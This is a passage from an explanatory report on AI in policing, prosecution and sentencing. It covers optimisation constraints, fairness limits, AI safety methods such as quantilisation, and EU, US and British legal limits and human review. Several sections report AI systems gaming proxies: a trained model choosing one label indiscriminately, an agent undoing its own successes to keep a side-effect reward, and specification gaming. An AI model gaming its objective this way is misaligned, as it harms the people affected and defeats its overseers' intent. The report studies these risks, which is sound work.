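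Research on sentencing is more encouraging. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. This suggests the models weren't unusually harsh, but a model could do well on this test by always giving a typical sentence. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences a whole judgement, but more prone to seeing victims as virtuous.

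Deciding whether to prosecute at all seems harder. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 memos based on 20 real police reports. The model usually recommended prosecution, even when they asked it to act for the defence or added clear police misconduct. It did not treat Black and white suspects very differently. However, the model was already old when the study came out.

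Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, tested much newer models on 4,630 real decisions by Chinese prosecutors. The scores below combine how many cases of each type a model found with how often it was right when it chose that label, and 1 is perfect:

| Prosecutors' decision | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Drop for lack of evidence | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
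| Drop because the law excludes liability | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Drop because punishment is unnecessary | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The models were much worse at identifying cases that prosecutors dropped, partly because such cases are rare in the data. The scores don't show whether the models were too harsh or too lenient overall. In one example, a driver caused a fatal accident, then surrendered, compensated the victim's family and received their forgiveness. Gemini identified these mitigating factors but still recommended prosecution, whereas the prosecutors dropped the case.

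Lu and colleagues also tried to train a smaller model by rewarding it for matching prosecutors' decisions. Prosecutors had dropped 55% of the training cases for lack of evidence, and the model learned to choose that label almost indiscriminately. On the test cases, it identified 91% of those dropped for this reason, up from 24% before training. But only 8% of the cases it gave this label had been dropped for lack of evidence, down from 64%. Here the optimiser made the model extremely lenient, and training data full of prosecutions could presumably make a model just as severe.

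## Putting limits inside the optimisation

Agencies can prevent many extreme recommendations by changing the problem they give the software. They can add a *penalty*, which subtracts something from the objective for each unit of harm a plan does, or a *constraint*, a limit the system may not cross however much its objective would improve. Let $G(a)$ be the offences that plan $a$ prevents, $H(a)$ the harm it does, $\lambda$ the price of a unit of harm and $H_{\max}$ the limit. The two problems are then:

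$$\text{Penalty: maximise } G(a) - \lambda H(a)$$

$$\text{Constraint: maximise } G(a) \text{ subject to } H(a) \le H_{\max}$$

### Three plans for one neighbourhood

Suppose a force has three possible plans for a neighbourhood with a burglary problem, and it decides that stopping one person is as bad as 0.03 burglaries. With invented numbers, the plans score:

| Plan | Burglaries prevented | People stopped | Value with the penalty | Value if burglary doubles |
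|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patrol | 6 | 20 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| Patrol with some stops | 10 | 100 | **7.0** | 17.0 |
| Checkpoint on every road | 30 | 1,000 | 0.0 | **30.0** |

At first, the penalised system and a system constrained to 150 stops both select the patrol with some stops. But if predicted burglary doubles, so that each plan is predicted to prevent twice as many burglaries, the penalised system switches to checkpoints and stops 1,000 people, while the constrained system keeps the same plan. The penalised system would also switch if burglary hadn't risen and a clerk had entered every report twice.

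A constraint is therefore better protection against errors in the forecast, but it's cruder because it puts no penalty on stops below the limit. A system with only the constraint would make 50 extra stops to prevent an expected tenth of a burglary. I think most forces would want both a penalty for each stop and a limit on the total.

 Neither of them covers harm that officers don't record. If they start calling stops "conversations", the plan meets the limit on paper.

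The criminologist Wheeler, in *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, points out that a penalty and a constraint can often produce the same result, but the size of a penalty takes some adjusting. In another example, he simulates 1,000 tax returns and picks the 100 audits with the largest expected return, about 88% of which should find fraud. Requiring that 90% find fraud lowers the expected return from $7,287,915 to $7,229,140, a loss of less than 1%. Above about 91%, the losses become severe. An agency should work out how much expected return each of several possible limits would sacrifice before choosing one.

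### Action lists, caps and abstention

The simplest constraint is a list of permitted actions. For example, the system might be allowed to suggest patrols, better street lighting or offers of support, but not stops, raids or detention. It then can't recommend detention, however wrong its forecasts or harm weights are. The drawback is that it also can't recommend a stop, even where a stop would do the most good.

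A list restricts the software, though, not the officers. PredPol recommended only places, and officers still decided whom to search there. Vague entries are another weakness. Home visits in Pasco County led to arrests and fines, even though "visit the person at home" sounds mild. An entry such as "offer a place on a job scheme, through someone with no power of arrest" would be much harder to abuse.

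*MONA* (2025), a paper on training AI systems safely, describes restricted action lists as suitable for low-risk settings but not for general-purpose AI. This limitation matters little for software that ranks map squares, but it matters more for language models, because an officer can ask one anything and it can suggest anything in reply.

Caps limit how much enforcement any one person or area receives. In Pasco, Robert Jones said deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year. A cap of two visits a month would have allowed 24. A penalty on total visits would not protect people in his position, because a system can keep the total low and still send most of the visits to a few families. The cap has to include visits that officers make on their own initiative, so officers need to log those visits in a shared record.

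Caps can also result in more crime. In the earlier example of knife searches in two groups, under the plan that prevented the most offences, police searched everyone in group B and 240 offences remained. If police could search at most 60% of either group, the best plan would leave 268.

Abstention means making no recommendation when there is too little evidence. Suppose a police force considers an action justified only for people with at least a 5% risk of offending. If 2 of 20 similar people offended in the past, the estimated risk is 10%, but the true risk could plausibly be from 1% to 32%, so the system should abstain. If 200 of 2,000 offended, the range is about 9% to 11%, so the system can recommend the action.

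These ranges reflect only sampling error, so a model trained on a million biased arrests will produce a narrow range around the wrong number. Abstaining from patrols can also backfire, since a force needs some patrols in quiet areas to correct its data. It makes more sense to abstain only from intrusive actions against people.

### Equal patrols in Indianapolis

Researchers have designed several fairness limits specifically for policing. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, added a penalty to a model of PredPol's type. Two of them, Mohler and Brantingham, co-founded PredPol. For each racial group $m$, they calculated $p_m$, the share of the group's residents who live in a patrolled cell on an average day. They then chose the model's parameters to maximise:

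$$\log L - \chi \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

Here $\log L$ measures how well the model fits past crimes, the sum runs over all pairs of groups, and $\chi$ sets the strength of the penalty. If 4% of Black residents and 2% of white residents live in patrolled cells, that pair adds only 0.0004 to the sum, so $\chi$ has to be very large to have any effect.

Mohler and colleagues fitted the model to Indianapolis crimes from 2012 and used it to choose 50 cells to patrol, each 300 metres across, for every day of 2013. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents 2 to 4 times as much. With the penalty, patrol levels were close to even for robbery and car theft, but Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more for assault and burglary. The researchers attribute this remaining gap, which a constraint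 would not have allowed, to having fixed $\chi$ in advance.

The accuracy score is the share of crimes that fall in the chosen cells divided by those cells' share of the city's area, so choosing cells at random gives a score of 1. The ordinary model scored 30% to 250% higher than the penalised model, which means the penalty lowered the score by between about a quarter and 70%. The penalised model still scored between 6 and just over 15.

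Whether equal patrols are worth the lost accuracy depends on why recorded crime differs between neighbourhoods. If police had recorded more crime in Black neighbourhoods only because they made biased arrests there, the model would be less accurate only at predicting police records, not crime. But if Black residents suffer more burglaries, equal patrols take protection away from them, as Mohler and colleagues warn. Losing protection seems the greater danger for burglary and car theft, which are mostly reported by victims.

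The penalty also alters the crime forecast, which a council may be using for other purposes. Wheeler prefers to leave the forecast unchanged and put the limit in the allocation rule.

### Limiting the racial share of stops in New York

Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, describes a method that does this. The software picks a fixed number of hotspots with as much crime as possible, subject to a limit on the expected stops of minority residents. In outline, for 20 hotspots and a limit of 80%:

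$$\text{maximise } \sum_i c_i D_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i D_i = 20, \quad \sum_i m_i D_i \le 0.8 \sum_i s_i D_i$$

$D_i$ is 1 if the software picks cell $i$ and 0 otherwise, $c_i$ is the cell's crime, $s_i$ is the number of stops police would make there, and $m_i$ is the number of those stops that would involve minority residents.

Wheeler tried this on New York police data. About 90% of the people police stopped in the city were from minorities, who made up about 70% of residents. In all but one of the 20 cells with the most violent crime, the minority share of stops was above 95%. Getting it down to 80% meant choosing cells with only about 55% as much crime. Small improvements can require a much smaller drop in the crime covered. Swapping a cell with 30 predicted crimes and 90% minority stops for one with 28 crimes and 50% minority stops lowers the total by two crimes. Wheeler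 thinks the realistic best case is for a police department to promise that its software won't make the existing disparity worse.

He also argues that the problem would remain even with perfectly objective crime data, because hotspots tend to be in minority neighbourhoods. This is right as long as patrols lead to stops, but if officers in hotspots made few stops, the force could keep them where the crime is and still reduce the disparity. Limiting stops directly therefore looks better than moving patrols away from victims. Another weakness of limiting a *share* is that police can meet the limit by stopping more white people without reducing stops of anyone else.

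### Equal chances of discovery in Philadelphia

*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* limits differences in the chance that police discover an offence. If $f_i$ is that chance in district $i$, an allocation is "α-fair" when, for every pair of districts:

$$|f_i - f_j| \le \alpha$$

The algorithm learns from its own results. If ten officers in a district find ten crimes, there may have been many more, so the algorithm treats ten as a minimum when it estimates the district's crime rate. Each day it updates its estimates for every district and picks the best fair allocation for them. The paper proves that this works if daily crime counts follow a known type of distribution. Without such an assumption, any method guaranteed to end up fair must at some point send huge numbers of officers to each district in turn.

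In data on reported crimes from 21 Philadelphia districts, fairness limits seemed to reduce the number of crimes discovered by very little. A limit of $\alpha = 0.1$ with 50 officers did not reduce it at all, and neither did a limit of 0.04 with 400 officers.

The result for 50 officers is weaker than it looks. The city averaged 564 reported crimes a day, and the simulation lets each officer find at most one, so police could discover only about 9% of them. A limit of ten percentage points would allow one district a 10% chance of discovery and another no chance. The simulation also assumes that an officer always finds a crime if any are left, though real officers often find nothing. With so few officers, almost any way of spreading them out would discover about 50 crimes in the simulation, so a fairness limit was bound to reduce discoveries very little.

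The definition also places no limit on what happens to people who haven't committed an offence, as the paper acknowledges. A force could satisfy it while searching far more innocent people in one district than in another.

All three tests used historical records, and none directed a real patrol. Semsar and colleagues add that racial fairness and accuracy were unrelated in their Baltimore simulations, and that some settings did better on both. They contrast this with the loss of accuracy that Mohler and colleagues found. But Semsar and colleagues compared different systems and settings, whereas Mohler and colleagues added a limit to one system. Adding a limit can never improve the best achievable value of the objective, though it may leave that value unchanged.

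### Equal search rates in Texas

A limit can even improve results if officers weren't already making the best choices. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied drivers stopped for speeding by the Texas Highway Patrol. At the same places and times, troopers were about 160% more likely to search Black drivers than white drivers, and 70% more likely to search Hispanic drivers. Yet compared with searches of white drivers, searches of Black drivers were about 15% less likely to find contraband, and searches of Hispanic drivers about 30% less likely.

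This doesn't settle whether equal search rates would find less. If troopers search the most suspicious drivers first, extra searches of white drivers might find very little. Feigenberg and Miller tested this by comparing troopers whose search rates ranged from almost zero to 3% of the drivers they stopped. Which trooper stopped a given speeding driver was close to random. Troopers who searched more had about the same hit rate, so their extra searches were about as productive as the rest.

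For example, suppose troopers stop 10,000 white drivers and 5,000 Black drivers. They search 1% of the white drivers and find contraband in 33% of those searches. They search 2.6% of the Black drivers and find it in 28%. In total, they make 230 searches and find contraband about 69 times. If they made 230 searches but searched both groups at the same rate, they would find it about 72 times.

Feigenberg and Miller also estimated that if the agency moved the troopers who search most to areas with more white drivers, the gap between Black and white drivers would shrink by more than 60% and the gap for Hispanic drivers would disappear. Troopers would also find more contraband.

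Nobody has ordered troopers to do either, and they might resist or search less carefully if ordered to. Equal rates could also increase offending if Black or Hispanic drivers responded more strongly to searches. The study found little sign of this. When Texas sent many more troopers to the border region in 2014, searches rose sharply but the hit rate hardly changed. The result depends on troopers being poor at telling which drivers are carrying contraband, and other forces may be better at it.

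### Choosing at random among good plans

The remaining safeguards come from general AI safety research. Researchers have tried some of them in games and on AI agents, but apparently nobody has used them to direct police.

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Instead of taking the highest-scoring action, the system ranks ordinary actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of choosing an ordinary action, because the system can pick any action at most $1/q$ times as often as people do. With $q = 0.1$, an action that people take 1% of the time can come up at most 10% of the time.

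Suppose a force has records of 1,000 weekly plans. Of these, 990 did 1 unit of harm each and ten were mass-search sweeps that did 200 units each, for an average of 2.99. The software ranks the plans by predicted arrests and picks at random from the top 100. If all ten sweeps are in the top 100, the expected harm is 20.9 units a week, which is within the bound of 29.9, ten times the average. Software that always picked the plan with the most predicted arrests would order a sweep every week and cause 200 units of harm each time.

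Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 plans were sweeps. The average harm is then 100.5 and the bound is 1,005, about five times the harm of a sweep, so the bound guarantees nothing. The top 100 plans could all be sweeps, in which case quantilising does the same harm as maximising. A force with Pasco's habits would get very little protection from quantilising. It could delete the sweeps from the records first, but then it would be relying on a list of permitted actions.

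*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example of the same weakness in a related method, which limits how far a system can move from its usual outputs. The true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.60 with one flawed proxy, but fell to 0.04 with another whose errors lay close to the usual outputs.

Repeated choices can also compound the risk. Suppose one sweep does little lasting damage, but sweeps in two consecutive weeks cause a riot. Suppose also that past sweeps fell at random, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of sweeps in both weeks of any given pair. Making a fresh quantilised choice each week could raise that chance 100-fold, to 1 in 100, even though $q$ is still 0.1.

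*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilisation has a useful guarantee only when there is a limit to how far the proxy can understate an action's true value. Arrest counts overstate a plan's value by leaving out the harm to innocent people, but they may also understate it by leaving out deterrence. In three simulated tasks, including a pinball game, Carey's quantilisers always beat systems that maximised the proxy. At least one quantiliser clearly beat imitating people in one task, but in the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation.

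According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), quantilisation is probably not worthwhile, because it makes a system worse at everything it does. This objection is weaker in policing, where the loss from choosing the fifth-best patrol plan may be small.

### Penalties on side effects

Designers can't list every harm in advance, so some researchers have proposed penalising side effects in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how far an action reduces the range of situations that remain possible afterwards:

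$$d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} \max\left(R_0(s) - R_a(s),\ 0\right)$$

There are $n$ possible future situations $s$. $R_0(s)$ is how easy it would be to reach $s$ if the system did nothing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $R_a(s)$ is how easy it would be after the action.

For example, the penalty might cover four situations for one man: having a job, renting a flat, living with his children and moving abroad. Each starts at 0.9. If a month in detention lowers the first to 0.4 and the second to 0.6 and leaves the other two unchanged, the penalty is $(0.5 + 0.3)/4 = 0.2$. A patrol past his house would score close to zero. But someone still has to choose the situations and estimate how policing affects them, and police software has no model of people's lives to base those decisions on.

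The comparison with doing nothing can also give a system an incentive to undo its own successes. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a system that earns a reward for rescuing a vase and then breaks it, because the vase would have been broken if the system had never acted. Similarly, if a support programme got someone into work, the system could treat that person's job as a side effect to undo. The paper proposes comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes this incentive.

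Penalties of this kind may work partly by making a system do less. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents received requests for favours, some of which would harm an absent team. A penalty on such harm cut the share of these risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Automatic feedback about downstream errors seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours. The people a patrol plan affects are also absent when the software makes it, so feedback on fruitless searches might be useful alongside a penalty.

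### Uncertainty about the objective

A system can also treat its objective as uncertain and look for a plan that does reasonably well under every plausible version. In the earlier example of three areas, the Cambridge index favoured a patrol in Riverside and the Severity Score favoured Hillcrest. This table shows how much harm each area has on the two indices, as a percentage of the highest-scoring area:

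| Area | Cambridge index | Severity Score | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 16% | 44% | 16% |
| Riverside | 100% | 68% | **68%** |
| Hillcrest | 13% | 100% | 13% |

Riverside is the safest choice for a force that can't decide between the indices. Manski's planner used similar worst-case reasoning about deterrence. A stricter rule would allow severe actions only if they were worthwhile under every version of the objective, and would otherwise leave the decision to people.

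This works only if at least one version includes the harm, but neither index counts fruitless searches. Worst-case reasoning can also be too cautious, since someone can nearly always think of an objective under which a patrol does more harm than good.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, and that specifying the objective well enough to avoid this would take an impractical amount of information. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

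Their theorem concerns systems far more capable than patrol software, and in their setting a system that acts at random is harmless. But when a system's recommendations lead directly to detention, even random choices would lock people up. The most important capability to limit in police software is therefore the power to recommend severe actions, however simple the model behind it.

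## Legal limits, human review and public consent

An agency that writes limits into its own software can also remove them. Legislators, courts, human reviewers and the public can impose limits that are harder to remove, but none of these checks covers every system.

### The EU's ban on predicting who will offend

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans selling or using AI to predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the prediction is based solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. Examples of these characteristics in the Act's preamble include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban is based on the principle that the state should judge people on their actual behaviour.

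The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives three examples of systems that are probably illegal:

- A police tool predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status.
- A tax authority searches every return for criminal fraud, using characteristics such as dual nationality and number of children.
- A police force rates children's risk of future violence or theft partly by the risk scores of their siblings and friends.

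The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). About a year after the Act's bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had announced any action under them, which could mean that agencies were obeying the law or that nobody was checking.

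### What the ban leaves out

Because the ban applies only to predictions based "solely" on the prohibited grounds, a tool escapes it if its predictions also rest on something else that meets the European Commission's test of being "real, substantial and meaningful". Under the Act itself, for example, software may support a person's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Detectives who suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because the pair tried to buy guns in dark web chat groups can use software that combines crime maps with the suspects' number-plate records. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial can consult a risk score, even one that uses income and age group.

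Maps of places fall outside the ban because they don't assess any particular individual, so PredPol's maps would have been legal. But if a system rated someone's risk of offending partly by the crime rate on their street, the Commission would treat it as scoring a person.

The ban covers only criminal offences. If the tax authority in the Commission's example said it was looking for administrative irregularities instead of criminal fraud, Article 5(1)(d) would no longer apply, even if its checks later uncovered crimes. The Act's separate ban on social scoring might still apply to the tool. EU courts also decide for themselves what counts as criminal, so an agency can't avoid the ban just by relabelling an offence. Predictions about companies are generally outside the ban too.

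According to Jorgensen and colleagues, critics think the Act's law enforcement exceptions are broad enough to permit many of the practices it appears to restrict. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines define "objective and verifiable facts". It also notes that the Act exempts AI used exclusively for national security, but that the guidelines don't explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins. A tool used for both purposes has to comply with the Act.

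The argument for predictive policing is that it helps forces with few officers use them efficiently and act before an offence happens, benefits that the Commission acknowledges. This is a good argument for letting detectives analyse data on someone they already have evidence against. It's less convincing as a reason to leave predictive maps unrestricted. Although these maps don't identify suspects, patrols lead to stops, and a feedback loop can develop without any personal data.

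### Duties on high-risk systems

A tool that predicts offending but is not banned normally counts as "high-risk" under the Act. Before using one, a public body must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The staff who oversee it need the training and authority to question its output and to stop using it if necessary. They must also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily.

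The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a European Commission page, lists as high-risk a score for the risk that a young detainee will reoffend and a tool that predicts who will become a victim of domestic violence. According to the page, a map that gives neighbourhoods crime scores without profiling individuals is not high-risk. A city that bought a system like PredPol's would therefore face neither the ban nor the high-risk duties, and the Act would not require it to check for a feedback loop. The Commission could still change this. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission published its classification guidelines as a non-binding draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

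The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The law did not change the ban on predicting individual offending. According to the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the duties were delayed because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up regulators.

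If a system is already in use on 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that starts using a reoffending score in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without meeting the duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is accepting comments on a draft of the form for the rights assessment until 15 January 2027.

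### Can a predicted hotspot justify a stop?

In the United States, the main legal limit on predictive policing is the Fourth Amendment, which requires an officer to have reasonable suspicion that a particular person is involved in a crime before stopping them. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a "high-crime area" can add to an officer's other reasons for suspicion but isn't enough by itself. A forecast of crime presumably shouldn't count for more than a record of it, so officers shouldn't be able to stop someone just for walking through a square flagged on PredPol's map. A prosecutor could still argue that the map strengthened another reason for suspicion, such as the person running away from a patrol car.

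A hotspot prediction may be a good reason to send a patrol, but it's a very weak reason to search anyone, because it gives very little information about any one person there. In the worked example of PredPol's model, recent burglaries raised a cell's predicted rate from 0.05 to 0.11 incidents a day. If 500 people pass through the cell daily and a different one of them commits each incident, the chance that a given passer-by will commit one that day rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,500.

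Officers already use the term "high-crime area" loosely. Grunwald and Fagan (2019), in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, examined more than two million stops that New York police made between 2007 and 2012. After each stop, the officer had to record the grounds for suspicion on a form with about 20 boxes, and officers ticked "high-crime area" in 57% of stops, more often than any other ground. In 98% of the city's small census areas, they ticked it in at least 30% of stops.

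Actual crime rates explained only 1% of the variation in whether officers ticked the box. This figure makes their choices look more random than they were, because even a useful predictor explains little of the variation in a yes-or-no choice. If officers ticked the box in 52% of stops in the safer half of the city and 62% in the more dangerous half, the difference would also explain about 1% of the variation. Still, a 10-point difference is small for a label that is supposed to describe the area.

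The chance of a tick rose more between an area with almost no Black residents and one where everyone was Black than between the safest area in the city and the most dangerous. Officers also differed widely. After allowing for where they worked, about a quarter ticked the box in only 25% of their stops, while another 40% ticked it in more than 75%.

When officers ticked the box, they were less likely to make an arrest or find a weapon, after allowing for their other stated reasons. Grunwald and Fagan suggest that officers may use the label to strengthen their weakest stops. The forms can't prove this, since officers completed them afterwards and there is no comparable record of the people they chose not to stop. (Fagan was also an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over these stops.)

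Most courts accept an officer's word that an area is high-crime. A published map would at least give them something to check that claim against. But a map built from incidents that police discovered could turn past stops into evidence for new ones, so a court would need to know which records went into it.

The suspicion rule is also weak because courts ask whether the facts justify a stop and disregard the officer's real motive. A minor traffic offence can therefore be enough, as it was in the Montana stop that followed a Border Patrol tip.

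### City bans

Some American cities have gone further than federal law. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020, but its council can approve a tool if satisfied by evidence that it protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias. Oakland, whose drug arrests featured in Lum and Isaac's simulation, banned predictive policing in early 2021. A later council can reverse such decisions. New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed its police to use facial recognition again in 2022. A city can also set conditions instead of a ban. Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* cites San José, whose AI principles cover all city departments, including the police.

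City bans don't bind county sheriffs or federal agencies, which ran several of the systems that caused the most trouble. The table shows what each kind of rule would probably have stopped if it had applied where the system was in use:

| System | EU ban | US suspicion rule | City ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol's maps | Nothing, because they rank places | Stops with no other grounds | The whole system |
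| Pasco County's ratings of schoolchildren | Probably the ratings, if the software counted as AI | Nothing, because a rating isn't a stop | Nothing, because a county sheriff ran it |
| Border Patrol's tips from financial data | Possibly the tips, unless they counted as national security | Nothing, if the driver broke a traffic rule | Nothing the federal unit did |
| IRS audits of credit claimants | Nothing, if the audits were administrative | Nothing | Nothing |
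| ELITE | Nothing, because its score is for addresses | Arrests without an individual assessment, as in Oregon | Nothing |

None of these rules would have applied to the IRS's choice of label. Discrimination law might apply, but someone would first have to discover the racial disparity in audits, which is hard without records of race.

### Guidance and disclosure in Britain

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, where the rules for police AI are mostly voluntary. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *AI Playbook for Policing* advises forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to check for racial disparities. Jorgensen and colleagues say that such guidance gives little help with doing these checks, and that forces rarely carry them out or share the results.

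Disclosure is just as patchy. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. The standard became mandatory for central government departments in December 2024, but not for police forces, which are operationally independent. As of 2025, police forces had published only two records. The public register that PoliceAI promised for autumn 2026 could improve disclosure if it covers every force and includes tools that forces have abandoned.

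British courts can also set limits. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, finding that the policy constrained officers enough to satisfy human rights law. The ruling suggests that a force with no clear written rules for a predictive tool would be in a weaker position if challenged, although the case wasn't about prediction.

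The policy's legality doesn't show that such a system treats people equally. A month earlier, Essex Police had paused its own use of live facial recognition after a study found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people. The force had commissioned the study itself, although no law required it to.

### Does human review catch mistakes?

Agencies often answer concerns about software by promising that a person will make the final decision. In the EU, this promise doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk class, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, in its account of the draft guidelines. Whether it protects anyone depends on what the person does, and the evidence varies enormously:

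- In Xinjiang, officials may have cleared fewer than 2% of the people whom the platform flagged in one week.
- Spanish police can overrule VioGén, software that estimates a woman's risk of further domestic violence. The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accepted its score about 95% of the time.
- EU law requires officers to review each air passenger whom software flags as a possible terrorist or serious criminal. According to figures that the EU's top court cited in 2022, these reviews rejected at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019.

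Airport officers most likely rejected so many of the software's matches because they could check them. If software confuses a passenger with a wanted man of the same name, a passport number or date of birth may reveal the mistake. A Spanish officer has no equivalent fact to check a "low" risk score against. She may also fear being blamed if she overrules the software and someone dies.

People can catch a bad score when they have information the software lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who answered calls about child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff heard from the caller and could look up the family's history. A technical fault sometimes made their screening tool show the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval.

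Overruling the software does not always improve decisions. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail, partly so they would release more low-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

An override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, can't show whether review works. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 50 will offend. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the flags at random clears about 48 of the 950 people who won't offend and two or three of the 50 who will. Another reviewer could reject the same number of flags and clear only people who won't offend. To tell the two reviewers apart, the agency has to follow up the cases they rejected, or include test cases with deliberately wrong scores and check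 who catches them.

Time also limits human review. If the software flags 1,000 people a week and two reviewers each work 40 hours, they have less than five minutes per person. Participants in Jorgensen and colleagues' workshop doubted whether software saves any time once someone has checked its output properly. An agency that has already budgeted for the savings will be tempted to cut back on checking.

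Reviewers also see one case at a time, so they can miss errors that appear only in the totals. In the urn model of a feedback loop, each patrol goes to an area where police have found crime, so a sergeant approving patrols individually would have no reason to object. The Dutch probation service used a reoffending score called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it took an investigation to establish that the tool misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The justice ministry then told the service to fix the tool or stop using it.

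Review is most likely to help when reviewers have facts that the software lacked, enough time to examine them, and the authority to say no without damaging their careers. Reviewers should record their reasons, even when they agree with the software, and somebody else should regularly check the totals by area and group. Reviewers also need objective criteria, according to the EU court's ruling on air passengers, because otherwise their own prejudices could replace bias in the software.

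### What a British workshop would accept

People may not want a system even if it is lawful and has careful reviewers. The 30 participants in Jorgensen and colleagues' workshop (15 from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics) considered 13 uses of AI, with a focus on racial bias. They worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled at lunchtime to prevent anyone from dominating the same people all day. Each group could rate a use as low risk, medium risk (acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or unacceptable.

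All three groups that rated hotspot mapping chose medium. Participants liked the idea of planning where to send officers. They objected to using arrests as the main data and to treating more arrests as the goal, and they worried that patrols would just push crime elsewhere. They were more enthusiastic about maps that drew on a wider range of data and helped other agencies as well as the police.

All four groups that rated individual profiling rejected it. They thought racial bias was built into the records, and they couldn't see how predicting that someone would be arrested again would stop that person offending. The best such tools are right nearly 70% of the time, but better data or a more accurate model would probably not have changed participants' minds, because they objected to the idea itself. They suggested asking instead what would help the person not to reoffend, such as housing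 or a job. This would change the objective from identifying risky people to choosing useful support, and an agency would need data on what has helped similar people.

These views don't amount to public consent. The organisers recruited mainly through people involved in the police's own plan to improve how forces treat Black people, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. A participant pointed out that young people were missing too, though they are often the ones officers stop. Jorgensen and colleagues say it would be a misuse to cite their study as evidence that communities have been consulted about a technology or support it.

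The format could still help a force that is considering a particular system. It costs little, and the force can use it before signing a contract, while it is still easy to reject the system. For a hotspot map, the force should invite people who live in the squares the map would highlight. They stand to gain the most if patrols prevent robberies, and they or their children are the most likely to be searched.

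## Testing whether the system prevents crime

A system can be lawful and publicly acceptable without reducing crime. Evaluators can test whether the model predicts which places will appear in the crime records, whether acting on its predictions reduces crime, and how much enforcement burden that involves. Prediction is by far the easiest to test because it needs only past records, but accurate predictions guarantee little about the effect on crime or the enforcement burden.

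### A better forecast that prevents less

Suppose a city has 1,000 cells of equal size and 100 burglaries a month. Two maps each select 20 cells for patrols, with these invented results:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in the chosen cells without patrols | 20 | 12 |
| Share of them that patrols prevent | 5% | 25% |
| Burglaries prevented | 1 | 3 |
| People stopped | 200 | 50 |

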